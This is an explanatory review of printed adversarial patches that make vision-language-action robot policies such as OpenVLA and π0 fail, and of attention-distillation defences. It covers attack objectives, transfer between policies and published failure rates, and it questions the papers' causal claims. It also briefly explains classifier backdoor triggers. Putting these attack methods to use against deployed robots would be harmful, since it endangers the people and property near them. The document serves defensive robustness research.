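# Attention-based defences for robot policies: attention distillation, temporal consistency and whether stable attention means stable behaviour

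## Robot policies, attention maps and printed adversarial patches

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Given a picture of a table and the instruction "put the carrot in the bowl", the policy outputs one small movement of the arm. It then receives a new picture and outputs another movement, repeating this until the carrot is in the bowl or time runs out. Researchers build such policies on language models already trained on text and pictures from the internet. An attacker can make the robot fail by placing an optimised printed pattern in the camera's view, a weakness that computer-vision researchers have studied for years. Attention-based defences retrain the image-processing part of the policy so that the policy uses the same regions of the picture whether or not the pattern is there.

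Much of the work on this kind of defence comes from one group at the Guangdong Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Economy and Shenzhen University. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to keep its attention in place within single images. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) added a term for how attention changes over time. Both papers defend the policy OpenVLA.

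### One control step of OpenVLA

In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) published a policy of the same name, together with its weights. It has 7 billion parameters, and they trained it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Its open weights make it convenient to test, and Zhang and colleagues chose it because they could access its attention. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) had chosen it earlier, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, because it was the least robust of the policies they attacked. Improvements measured on OpenVLA therefore start from a low level of robustness.

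A control step begins with a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders, DINOv2 (strong on spatial detail) and SigLIP (strong on meaning), each divide it into small squares and compute a vector for every square. The network then joins the two vectors for each square end to end. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) reports 256 joined vectors of 2,176 numbers, which a small network called the projector converts into 256 image tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the width the language model works with. The tokens correspond to a 16 by 16 grid, so each represents a square 14 pixels across. This correspondence is only approximate, because the encoders mix information between squares and every token depends somewhat on the rest of the picture.

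According to Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, the image tokens come first in the sequence, followed by a fixed question about which action the robot should take, with the instruction inserted. Llama 2, the language model at the core of OpenVLA, processes all of this as one sequence. It is a causal decoder, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization* (2025) notes, which means that each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

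An action consists of seven numbers, which specify the gripper's displacement, its rotation, and whether it opens or closes. Llama 2 can only emit tokens from its vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used vocabulary entries to those bins. The model produces each action as seven tokens, one at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and software converts them back into numbers for the arm. The whole cycle runs about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. The policy keeps no record of earlier images, so each cycle uses only the current image and the instruction.

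π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), from the company Physical Intelligence, works differently at the output end. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attached a separate set of weights, the "action expert", to a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters. The expert outputs continuous numbers, with no bins, and it generates 50 future actions at once. It starts from 50 vectors of random noise, computes a direction in which to shift them all, moves them a tenth of the way, and repeats this ten times. (The training method behind this is flow matching, a relative of the diffusion models that generate images.) The robot then carries out 16 or 25 of the 50 actions before the policy receives fresh images, so π0 moves for half a second or more on the strength of one look, where OpenVLA gets a new picture for every movement.

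### What an attention map contains

Inside the language model, positions exchange information through attention. The standard definition is that of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position within reach, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

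$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training works poorly. The softmax replaces each score $s_j$ by $e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

Because the weights have a fixed sum, raising one token's score reduces the weights of the others. Suppose three image tokens score 2, 2 and 0, which gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If the last score rises to 5, the weights become roughly 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the first two tokens lose nine tenths of their influence although their scores have not changed. A patch that draws action-to-image attention away from the gripper and the target object in this way causes what the defence papers call "attention hijacking", or attention capture.

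The attention weights form a table with a row for each position that draws information and a column for each position it draws on. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, according to *ROCKET* (2026). Every head has its own queries, keys and values, so a single control step produces 1,024 tables. To see which parts of the image bear on the action, researchers keep the rows for the seven positions that produce action tokens and the columns for the 256 image tokens. Because the model predicts the next token, the last position of the prompt produces the first action token, the position holding the first action token produces the second, and so on.

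Each of the 1,024 tables has seven rows and 256 columns, which makes about 1.8 million weights per movement. Averaging over heads, layers and rows leaves 256 numbers, which form a 16-by-16 heatmap over the image. Each number is the average share of attention that one square receives while the policy produces a movement. Shi and colleagues build their action-to-image maps in roughly this way.

Averaging attention across heads hides the differences between them. If the averaged map puts half its weight on the gripper and half on a cup, every head may split its attention evenly, or half may focus on the gripper and half on the cup. The map also omits the value vectors, so it shows how much weight a token gets but not what the token contributes. For that reason alone, two identical maps can accompany different actions.

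Both defence papers describe "cross-attention" from a small set of "action queries" to the image, a description that fits OpenVLA only loosely. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Yin and Zhang write the formula this way, with keys and values computed from the image alone. OpenVLA has no cross-attention module. Kim and colleagues followed the design of most recent vision-language models, which put image tokens in the language model's own sequence and process them with ordinary self-attention. In OpenVLA, the defence papers' "cross-attention" must therefore be the part of the self-attention matrix with action tokens as rows and image tokens as columns. π0 also uses self-attention. Black and colleagues describe a second, smaller model, built for comparison, whose action module does cross-attend to the encoded images.

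In a joint sequence, each row of attention weights sums to one across the image, prompt and earlier action tokens. A policy can therefore shift weight from the image to the prompt, and a map rescaled to the image alone would hide the shift. Visual information can also reach the action indirectly, because prompt tokens attend to the image tokens before them and action positions attend to the prompt tokens. A defence that corrects only the action-to-image block leaves this indirect route uncorrected.

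The equivalent map for π0 would have 50 action rows, recomputed at each of the ten refinement steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked π0 but did not attempt this map, and they defended only OpenVLA. They write that extending the defence to policies with this kind of output would first require identifying the corresponding pathway.

### The printed patch and the closed loop

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a model fail when it is in view. The classic attacks on image classifiers changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and for that an attacker needs access to the image data itself. A patch changes one region in plain sight, and all it takes is a sheet of paper in the right place, which is why Xu and colleagues consider it the more realistic threat to a robot. The papers define the patched image by the same formula, though not always with the same letters:

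$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the pattern, $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, so the image outside the patch is unchanged. A camera sees a printed patch from changing angles and in changing light, so attackers optimise the pattern for its average effect over many randomly transformed views, a technique called expectation over transformation.

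Papers differ in how much knowledge they assume the attacker has. Yin and Zhang assume full access, so the attacker can compute gradients through the policy and any defence. The only limits are physical, since the pattern must be local, printable and effective under a real camera. Xu and colleagues designed an attack that needs the parameters of the policy's image and text encoders, but not those of the language model that processes their output. This difference has no practical effect for OpenVLA, because anyone can download the whole model. All of these attacks aim to make the robot fail in any way, rather than to make it perform a movement the attacker has chosen.

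A robot policy fails easily because it acts in a closed loop, where each movement affects the next image. An image classifier can mislabel one photograph without affecting the next. When a robot arm makes a wrong movement, the next image shows the arm in the wrong place, and if the demonstrations contained few such situations, the policy has learned little about how to recover. Yin and Zhang therefore conclude that a patch need not dominate the whole image, as long as it keeps disrupting the link between action and relevant evidence. By a rough calculation, a policy that chooses an acceptable movement 99 per cent of the time, and can never recover from a bad one, would get through 200 steps only about 13 per cent of the time. Real policies do better than that, and Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA sometimes recovers from an insecure grasp, but small disturbances still add up over a long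 task.

### Teacher and student

The defences use a general training method called distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from what another (the teacher) computes rather than from labelled answers. The student can be trained to match the teacher's final output or something internal, such as its features or attention weights. A loss function measures the mismatch, and training adjusts the student to reduce it while the teacher stays fixed.

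In these defences, the teacher and student start as copies of the same policy, whereas distillation usually transfers ability between different models. The teacher receives a clean image, and the student receives the same image with a patch pasted in. The teacher provides the target for every frame, so nobody has to label the data. Zhang and colleagues, like Yin and Zhang, update only the student's image encoder and discard the teacher after training, so the defended policy has the same architecture as the original and runs at the same speed. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, so it is unlikely to do much better under attack than the original does on clean images.

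### LIBERO and the failure rate

Most measurements of how well the original does on a clean table come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 130 household-style manipulation tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023, *LIBERO*) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and recorded 50 human demonstrations for each task. Robustness researchers generally use four suites of ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their position tells them apart. Object changes which object the robot has to pick up. Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them. Long contains the tasks with the longest sequences of movements, which Liu and colleagues took from a larger suite of 100 mixed tasks.

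The simulator checks a list of logical conditions, such as object A being on object B or a drawer being open, and ends the attempt as a success once all of them hold. The failure rate is the share of attempts that never meet all the conditions. It doesn't distinguish an arm that misses the bowl by a centimetre from one that sweeps everything off the table, and a clumsy route to the right final state still counts as a success.

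OpenVLA fails fairly often even without a patch. The table gives its percentage failure rates on clean images, with the figures from Kim and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues converted from success rates.

| Suite | Kim and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Object | 11.6 | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 20.8 | 25.5 |
| Long | 46.3 | 46.2 | 42.0 |

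The first two columns are nearly the same. The third comes from 200 attempts per suite, against 1,500 for Kim and colleagues, but a 14-point gap on Object is too wide to be chance alone. A different fine-tuned version of the model or a different test set-up is the more likely cause. Failure rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. OpenVLA fails so often on Long without an attack that a defended policy failing half the time there may be doing about as well as OpenVLA does when it isn't attacked. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0 also failed more often on Long, on 42.0 per cent of clean attempts, against 2.0 to 10.4 per cent in the three shorter suites.

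### Lever or trace

Zhang and colleagues argue that manipulation relies on a few small regions of the image, chiefly the gripper and the target object, and that robustness may depend on keeping the policy's attention there. This assumes that displaced attention causes the wrong movement, so correcting the attention should correct the movement. But both could be effects of the same damage, because a patch first alters the image tokens, and the network computes both keys and values from those tokens. Training could then repair the attention map while the content passing through it stays corrupted. A heatmap that shifts onto the patch just as the robot begins to fail is equally consistent with both explanations.

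## How a printed patch draws a policy's attention

A patch can take over a policy's attention without covering the gripper or the target object. For example, suppose one position that produces an action attends to four image tokens, which lie over the gripper, the target object, an empty part of the table and the corner where the patch will go. The softmax turns the tokens' scores into weights as follows.

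| Token | Score, clean | Weight, clean | Score, patched | Weight, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 2 | 0.440 | 2 | 0.045 |
| Target object | 2 | 0.440 | 2 | 0.045 |
| Background | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Patch location | 0 | 0.060 | 5 | 0.904 |

The gripper and the target object together receive about 88 per cent of the attention on the clean image and about 9 per cent when the patch is present. Attention to each of the three tokens outside the patch falls by the same factor, roughly ten, so the gripper still receives 7.4 times as much as the table. If a researcher cut the patch out of the heatmap and rescaled the rest, the map would look the same as it does for the clean image.

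The action position receives a weighted sum of value vectors. If the patch holds a share $p$ of the attention, that sum is

$$o=(1-p)\,o_{\text{rest}}+p\,v_{\text{patch}}$$

Here $v_{\text{patch}}$ is the patch's value vector, and $o_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. In the example, $p$ rises from 0.06 to 0.90, so the patch supplies nine tenths of the sum. How much harm this does depends on $v_{\text{patch}}$. A patch can also do damage while $p$ stays small, because the encoders mix information between squares, so a pattern in one corner can change $o_{\text{rest}}$.

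Real patches cover more than one token, so they can capture attention more easily than the example suggests. Most of the simulated tests used a patch covering a twentieth of the image, which is the area of about 13 of OpenVLA's 256 image tokens. Suppose that 13 other tokens cover the gripper and the target and score 2 each, and that the remaining 230 score 0. The patch then takes half of all the attention once each of its tokens scores about 3.2. A single patch token would need a score of 5.8 to do the same.

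A token's score rises when its key vector aligns more closely with the query or grows longer. Keys and values come from the same image tokens, so in practice a patch changes $p$ and $v_{\text{patch}}$ together. Yin and Zhang argue that fixation on the patch necessarily leaves less attention for task-relevant regions, which follows if the other scores stay the same. If the patch changes them too, the background could lose most of the attention, so only measurement can establish how much the gripper has lost.

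### Attacks on actions, features, attention and self-location

The published patch attacks target different parts of this computation. According to Xu and colleagues, the first systematic study of patches against VLA policies came from Wang and colleagues, who targeted the output. Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes OpenVLA's action tokens as far as possible from the correct ones. Their Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concentrates on the three numbers that specify the gripper's displacement. Both attacks need access to all of the policy's parameters, and neither includes an objective for attention.

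Xu and colleagues' attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), targets the image tokens before the language model processes them. It moves the tokens away from their clean values and disrupts their match with the instruction. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also attacks the image features, but with faint pixel changes instead of a printed pattern. It uses the image encoder's attention only to choose which pixels to change, and this choice made little difference. At an intermediate strength, OpenVLA's failure rate was 90.7 per cent without attention guidance and between 87.5 and 92.4 per cent with it.

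Three attacks include an explicit objective for attention. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, UPA-RFAS, which is unrelated to UPA despite the name. Its patch is optimised to disturb the image features, change the attention from the instruction's words to the image, and carry a misleading meaning. For the attention objective, the method uses the words that already attend most strongly to the image as a stand-in for whatever drives the action.

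Zhang and colleagues' attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), directly targets action-to-image attention. It also disturbs the image features and their match with the instruction, as EDPA does. Yin and Zhang's Visuomotor Attention-guided Semantic Attack (VASA) has the same three objectives and adds a penalty that keeps the pattern smooth enough to print well. The published failure rates of AGSD and VASA on three undefended policies are identical, including the margins of error, so VASA's results do not independently confirm AGSD's.

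Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VLA-Hijack* that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement relative to it. Their attack weakens the features of the real arm and gives the patch features that resemble an arm, so that the policy plans from the wrong starting point. Earlier results had hinted at this weakness. Xu and colleagues noticed that the EDPA, UADA and UPA patches all contained shapes resembling a robot arm, although none was optimised to look like one. They suspect that the image encoders have overfitted to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training image taken from a fixed external camera.

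Fu and colleagues found that a plain picture of an arm, used as the patch, disrupted other policies more than several optimised attacks did. One possible explanation is that the patch draws attention because it resembles an arm. Action positions already attend strongly to the gripper, so a pattern whose keys resemble the gripper's will also get a high attention score. Its value vectors will carry false information about where the arm is, and the high score will give that information more weight in the policy's computation.

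### Failure rates on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0

Most of these papers also include attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning recipe. Lu and colleagues report that its average success rate on LIBERO is 97.1 per cent, against 76.5 per cent for the original, and that its throughput is about 26 times higher. The table shows failure rates in per cent from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, averaged over the four suites. They ran UADA and UPA on OpenVLA only.

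| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Random pattern | 49.5 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| UADA | 97.3 | – | – |
| UPA | 97.4 | – | – |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 64.8 | 46.1 |
| AGSD | 100.0 | 97.7 | 62.6 |

OpenVLA has almost no resistance to any optimised patch, and even a random pattern doubles its failure rate. The attacks can't be ranked on OpenVLA because they all push its failure rate close to the maximum. They are easier to compare on the other two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which both use a wrist camera as well as the fixed one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps these policies resist patches. They also think π0 resists patches better than OpenVLA-OFT because its training included wrist images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT inherited encoders trained mainly on outside views. Both explanations remain conjecture because the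 three policies differ in many other ways.

On these two policies AGSD looks much stronger than EDPA, by 33 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 16 on π0, but part of the gap may come from differences in the test set-up. The EDPA figures match those of Xu and colleagues to the last decimal, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied them from the earlier paper without running the attack again. The two groups' conditions were not identical, since a random pattern made OpenVLA-OFT fail on 19.7 per cent of attempts in Zhang and colleagues' tests and on 14.3 per cent in Xu and colleagues'.

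Other figures differ slightly. Lu and colleagues found that UPA left OpenVLA with an average success rate of 10.3 per cent, which is a failure rate of about 90 per cent rather than 97. On the Object suite, Yin and Zhang report failure rates of 94.2 per cent for UADA and 100 per cent for UPA, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 92.0 and 94.2. Both of Yin and Zhang's numbers appear one row lower in Zhang and colleagues' table, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. These differences do not change the conclusion that undefended OpenVLA almost always fails.

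A printed patch is less effective on a real arm than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues tested an AGSD patch on PiPER, a tabletop robot arm, and it raised the average failure rate over three tasks from 28 to 77 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the smoothing of a real robot's trajectory and to slack in its mechanics, which can absorb some bad decisions.

### Transfer between policies

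An attacker who has one policy may want to disrupt another. The failure rates above measure whether this works only if the patch was optimised on a different policy from the one attacked. Xu and colleagues tested a mild version by optimising EDPA patches on each policy's base model and applying them to the version fine-tuned for LIBERO. The average failure rate was 75.1 per cent on OpenVLA, 29.8 on OpenVLA-OFT and 23.9 on π0, compared with 100, 64.8 and 46.1 per cent for patches optimised on the fine-tuned versions. A random pattern produced a failure rate of 19.4 per cent on π0, so the transferred patch added less than five points.

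Transfer between tasks works better. Patches that Xu and colleagues optimised on the Spatial suite made OpenVLA fail every attempt in the other three suites. The same patches made π0 fail an average of 48 per cent of attempts in those suites, nearly as many as the 52 per cent for patches optimised on each suite. The gap was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed 55 per cent of attempts with the Spatial patches and 73 per cent with patches optimised on each suite.

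Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS to transfer from one policy to another. A patch optimised on OpenVLA raised the failure rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites from 1.75 to 94.25 per cent, while none of the attacks they compared it with exceeded 58.75 per cent. Across four OpenVLA-OFT models, each trained on one suite, the failure rate averaged 56.5 per cent. The patch had far less effect on π0, raising its failure rate from 8 to 14 per cent. When they optimised the patch on footage of real robots and again tested it in simulation, π0's failure rate was 16.5 per cent.

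They explain transfer through features that policies share. Let $\Delta z$ be the shift that a patch causes in the image features of the attacker's policy, and $\Delta g$ the shift in the target policy. If a matrix $A$ maps the first feature space to the second, up to an error that changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when the patch appears, then $\Delta g$ equals $\Delta z\,A$ plus that change, and the triangle inequality gives

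$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

The smallest singular value of $A$, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, is the factor by which $A$ scales the direction it shrinks most. If $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is well above zero and $\varepsilon$ is small, a large shift in one policy guarantees some shift in the other. The evidence for this condition is indirect. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65 per cent of the variance in the target's features and that the best-matched directions correlated almost perfectly, but the guarantee depends on the worst-matched direction. The explanation still fits the results, since OpenVLA-OFT descends from OpenVLA, while π0 has a different backbone and different training data.

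Zhang and colleagues also present AGSD's results on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 as transfer from OpenVLA. But one of their figure captions describes patches optimised for OpenVLA-OFT, and if those patches produced the 97.7 per cent result, it measures a direct attack. The 62.6 per cent on π0 would be remarkable for transfer. It is roughly four times the failure rate that Lu and colleagues achieved by transfer, and it exceeds the 46.1 per cent that Xu and colleagues obtained with patches optimised on π0 itself. Until another group repeats the experiment with patches made only on OpenVLA, the π0 result is weak support for Yin and Zhang's claim that attention capture exploits a structural weakness common to these policies.

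Fu and colleagues report the broadest transfer test, on 12 models from OpenVLA and two other policy families, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The VLA-Hijack attack caused an average failure rate of 63.68 per cent, at least 42 percentage points higher than the earlier attacks in the comparison. All of these policies have to locate the robot arm in the image, whatever form their actions take, which may be why an attack on that ability transfers between them.

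### Cause, route or symptom

UADA, UPA and EDPA raise OpenVLA's failure rate to between 97 and 100 per cent. None of them has an objective for attention, but attention shifts under at least two of them. Xu and colleagues placed an EDPA patch in the corner of the image and mapped the attention from individual words to the image tokens, averaged over heads. In both the first and the last layer of the language model, attention from the words went mainly to the patch and much less to the arm and the objects. Fu and colleagues' map for UADA shows attention split between the real arm and the patch.

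EDPA optimises its patch without using the language model, so the attention capture that Xu and colleagues observed in that model must be a by-product of altered image tokens. Any patch changes the image tokens first, so attention capture could be how the damage reaches the action, or only a symptom of damage that reaches it another way.

A policy can fail even when a printed patch does not capture its attention. In Xu and colleagues' maps, attention stayed largely stable under a random pattern, and Yin and Zhang report that it stayed on the relevant regions. Yet random patterns raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25.3 to 46.7 per cent in Xu and colleagues' tests and from 23.2 to 49.5 per cent in Yin and Zhang's. A randomly placed patch sometimes covers an object the robot needs, which may explain some of these failures. The maps also show only a few selected examples.

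The clearest numerical evidence on the role of attention comes from Lu and colleagues, who removed one objective at a time from their attack. With all objectives in place, the four OpenVLA-OFT models succeeded on 61.5 per cent of attempts under patches optimised on real-robot footage. Without the attention objective they succeeded on 62.5 per cent, a difference well within chance for 400 attempts. Without the image-feature objective, success rose to 85.75 per cent, so the attack lost most of its effect. The attention objective therefore added almost nothing to an attack that already disturbed the features. The attack may still have depended on capturing attention, because disturbed features can draw attention to the patch without a separate attention objective, as they did under EDPA.

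Two papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Yin and Zhang, report another ablation with the same design. Each compares four patches on OpenVLA: a random one, one optimised only to draw attention, one optimised only for semantic disruption (shifting the image features and breaking their match with the instruction), and one optimised for all the objectives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention and semantic disruption are complementary, since each does harm alone and the combination does the most. Yin and Zhang conclude that attention alone does far more harm than semantic disruption alone, and call attention capture the primary driver of the policy's collapse. The conclusions are compatible, but both papers publish the results only as bar charts, without the underlying numbers, so a reader can't tell how much more harm the attention patch did or whether the two experiments measured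 the same thing.

Yin and Zhang's stronger conclusion also conflicts with their own main results. EDPA has the same two goals as their semantic patch and no attention objective, yet it makes OpenVLA fail on every attempt in all four suites. If their semantic patch did much less damage, it was probably a weak version of semantic disruption, and the attention patch outperforming it is little evidence of how the two kinds of attack compare in general.

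The attention-only patch is still the best evidence that capture contributes to failure, because it raised the failure rate even though its only stated goal was to capture attention. But such a patch also changes value vectors, so the result does not isolate the effect of attention. Lu and colleagues write that capturing attention does not guarantee a consistent effect on behaviour across policies and tasks, so they also give the patch a misleading meaning.

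Zhang and colleagues go further and write that attention capture "causally links" a local disturbance to compounding control errors. Their evidence is the ablation and heatmaps from four moments of a run in which attention collapses onto the patch and the robot fails. A direct test would be to leave the patch in view, force the attention weights back to the values they have without the patch, and count how often the robot still fails. If the robot recovered, attention would be the main route by which the patch causes failure, but if it still failed, the corrupted content of the image tokens would be enough to explain why.

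## Training a policy to copy the attention map of an undisturbed copy

Attention distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's attention map, to try to undo attention capture. Zhang and colleagues call their version Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), and Yin and Zhang call theirs Attention-Protective Fine-Tuning (APFT). The idea comes from ten years of work on image classifiers, where "attention" usually meant something other than the weights inside a transformer.

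### Attention transfer in image classifiers

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained small classifiers to copy the maps of larger ones. These were convolutional networks, which have no queries, keys or attention weights. Each layer outputs a stack of $C$ channels, and every channel holds one number, an activation, for each location in the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assumed that large activations, positive or negative, mark the locations that matter, so they squared the activations at each location $u$ and added them up:

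$$F(u)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}A_c(u)^2$$

A location with activations of 3 and −4 gets a value of 25, and one with activations of 1 and 1 gets a value of 2. The training loss combined the usual penalty for wrong labels with a penalty for the distance between the student's map and the teacher's, after both were rescaled to the same length.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, copying the teacher's attention map reduced one student's error from 8.77 to 7.93 per cent. Copying the teacher's full activations reduced it only to 8.51 per cent, so the map was the better target even though it discards most of what the teacher computes. Training the student on the teacher's output probabilities instead gave 7.41 per cent. Across four pairs of teacher and student, output matching and map matching each did better in two.

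*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of map to defend against backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images, so that the trained network assigns the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the compromised network on a clean 5 per cent of the training data and used that copy as the teacher. They then trained the compromised network itself, as the student, to match the teacher's activation maps on the same clean images and to predict their correct labels.

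Li and colleagues' method cut the average share of triggered images that received the attacker's label from 99.04 to 7.22 per cent across six attacks. Fine-tuning alone, which is how the teacher was trained, left it at 37.36 per cent. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) still considered the attack success rate after distillation too high. They also matched the relations between a network's attention maps, and report a reduction in that rate of up to 94.85 per cent compared with Li and colleagues' method.

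In both backdoor defences, the student trains on clean images and needs no examples of the trigger. The training setup in SARF and APFT is closer to the one in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024). That paper defends CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written label, against pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. The original model processes the clean image, a trainable copy processes the attacked one, and the loss penalises the distance between their attention maps. A second loss keeps the copy's maps on clean images close to the original's.

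The map of Yu and colleagues contains the dot product of the image feature at each location with the text vector for the correct label. It also differs from a transformer's attention weights, since its values can be negative and need not sum to one. On average across 16 datasets, unmodified CLIP classified only 4.90 per cent of attacked images correctly, and the method improved accuracy under attack by 9.58 per cent over the best earlier method.

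That success doesn't automatically carry over to robots. If a model pools its image features by averaging them, the average of these dot products is the dot product of the pooled feature with the text. That is almost the match score, so correcting the map nearly corrects the output. But in a robot policy, there are many layers of computation between an attention weight and the movement.

### One training step of SARF and APFT

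In a SARF training step, the program runs the teacher on a clean image and the student on a patched copy, and reads off the action-to-image attention in each. It then measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's, separately for each attention head and each of those positions, and averages the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}D_{\text{JS}}\!\left(P^{T}_{h,q}\,\|\,P^{S}_{h,q}\right)$$

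Here $H$ is the number of heads, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of action positions, $P^{T}$ and $P^{S}$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions over image tokens, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The program adds two more losses, one for the image features and one for the geometry of relevant regions, and adjusts the weights of the student's image encoder to reduce the total. The language model and the part that outputs actions stay frozen.

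APFT follows the same procedure with four consecutive images at a time. It averages the attention loss over the four steps and adds a loss for how attention moves from one step to the next. Both methods give attention distillation the largest weight, 1.0, compared with 0.5 for the feature loss and 0.3 for each of the other losses.

Comparing attention maps head by head detects differences that averaging would hide. If half of the teacher's heads attend only to the gripper and half only to a cup, while every student head splits its attention evenly between the two, a loss on the averaged maps would be zero. Compared head by head, each pair of maps differs by about 0.22 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the loss pushes each student head back towards the one object its teacher head attends to.

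Neither paper's formula has an index for layers, so it is unclear which of the language model's 32 layers the loss covers. Each action token depends on the ones before it, so if the patched student picks a different first token from the teacher, its later attention will differ because of that token as well as the patch. Giving both copies the same preceding tokens would avoid this, but neither paper says whether its training did so.

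The target map is also wrong when a patch covers the object the robot should pick up. The teacher receives the clean image, so it attends to the object's location, and the loss then trains the student to attend to the patch there. This may be harmless, or even useful if the encoder learns to infer what is behind the patch, but in these images a matching map does not mean that the student has located the object.

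A more important difference from the earlier work is that the published objectives of SARF and APFT contain no loss on the network's answers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis, Li and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all combined such a loss with map matching. SARF and APFT train the student to attend as the teacher does and to compute similar image features, but they never compare the two copies' actions. Comparing them would need no labels, since the teacher already computes a probability for each of the 256 possible values of every action number. Neither paper reports an experiment with this comparison, so the results can't show whether matching attention works better than matching the actions directly.

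### The distance between two attention maps

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by way of their midpoint $M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69 nats, when they have no token in common. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change it. The example of a captured head with four image tokens gives the following values.

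| Token | Teacher, clean image | Student, patched image | Midpoint | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0.440 | 0.045 | 0.2425 | 0.093 |
| Target object | 0.440 | 0.045 | 0.2425 | 0.093 |
| Background | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.0330 | 0.013 |
| Patch location | 0.060 | 0.904 | 0.4820 | 0.222 |

The total is about 0.42 nats, roughly 60 per cent of the maximum. The patch location accounts for a little over half of it, and the two useful tokens, the gripper and the target, account for most of the rest. Training can therefore reduce the loss both by lowering the patch's score and by raising the scores of those two tokens.

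Once a patch has taken nearly all the attention, the divergence is close to its upper limit and barely responds to small changes in the scores. In the example, the loss changes by 0.10 nats per unit change in the patch's score, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_k P_k\ln(P_k/Q_k)$, a common choice in distillation, would change by 0.84. If the patch held 99.9 per cent of the attention, with the rest in the same proportions, the rates would be 0.003 and 0.94. The attention loss therefore gives its weakest correction in the heads where the patch has taken the most attention, and training may depend on the feature loss to start correcting those heads.

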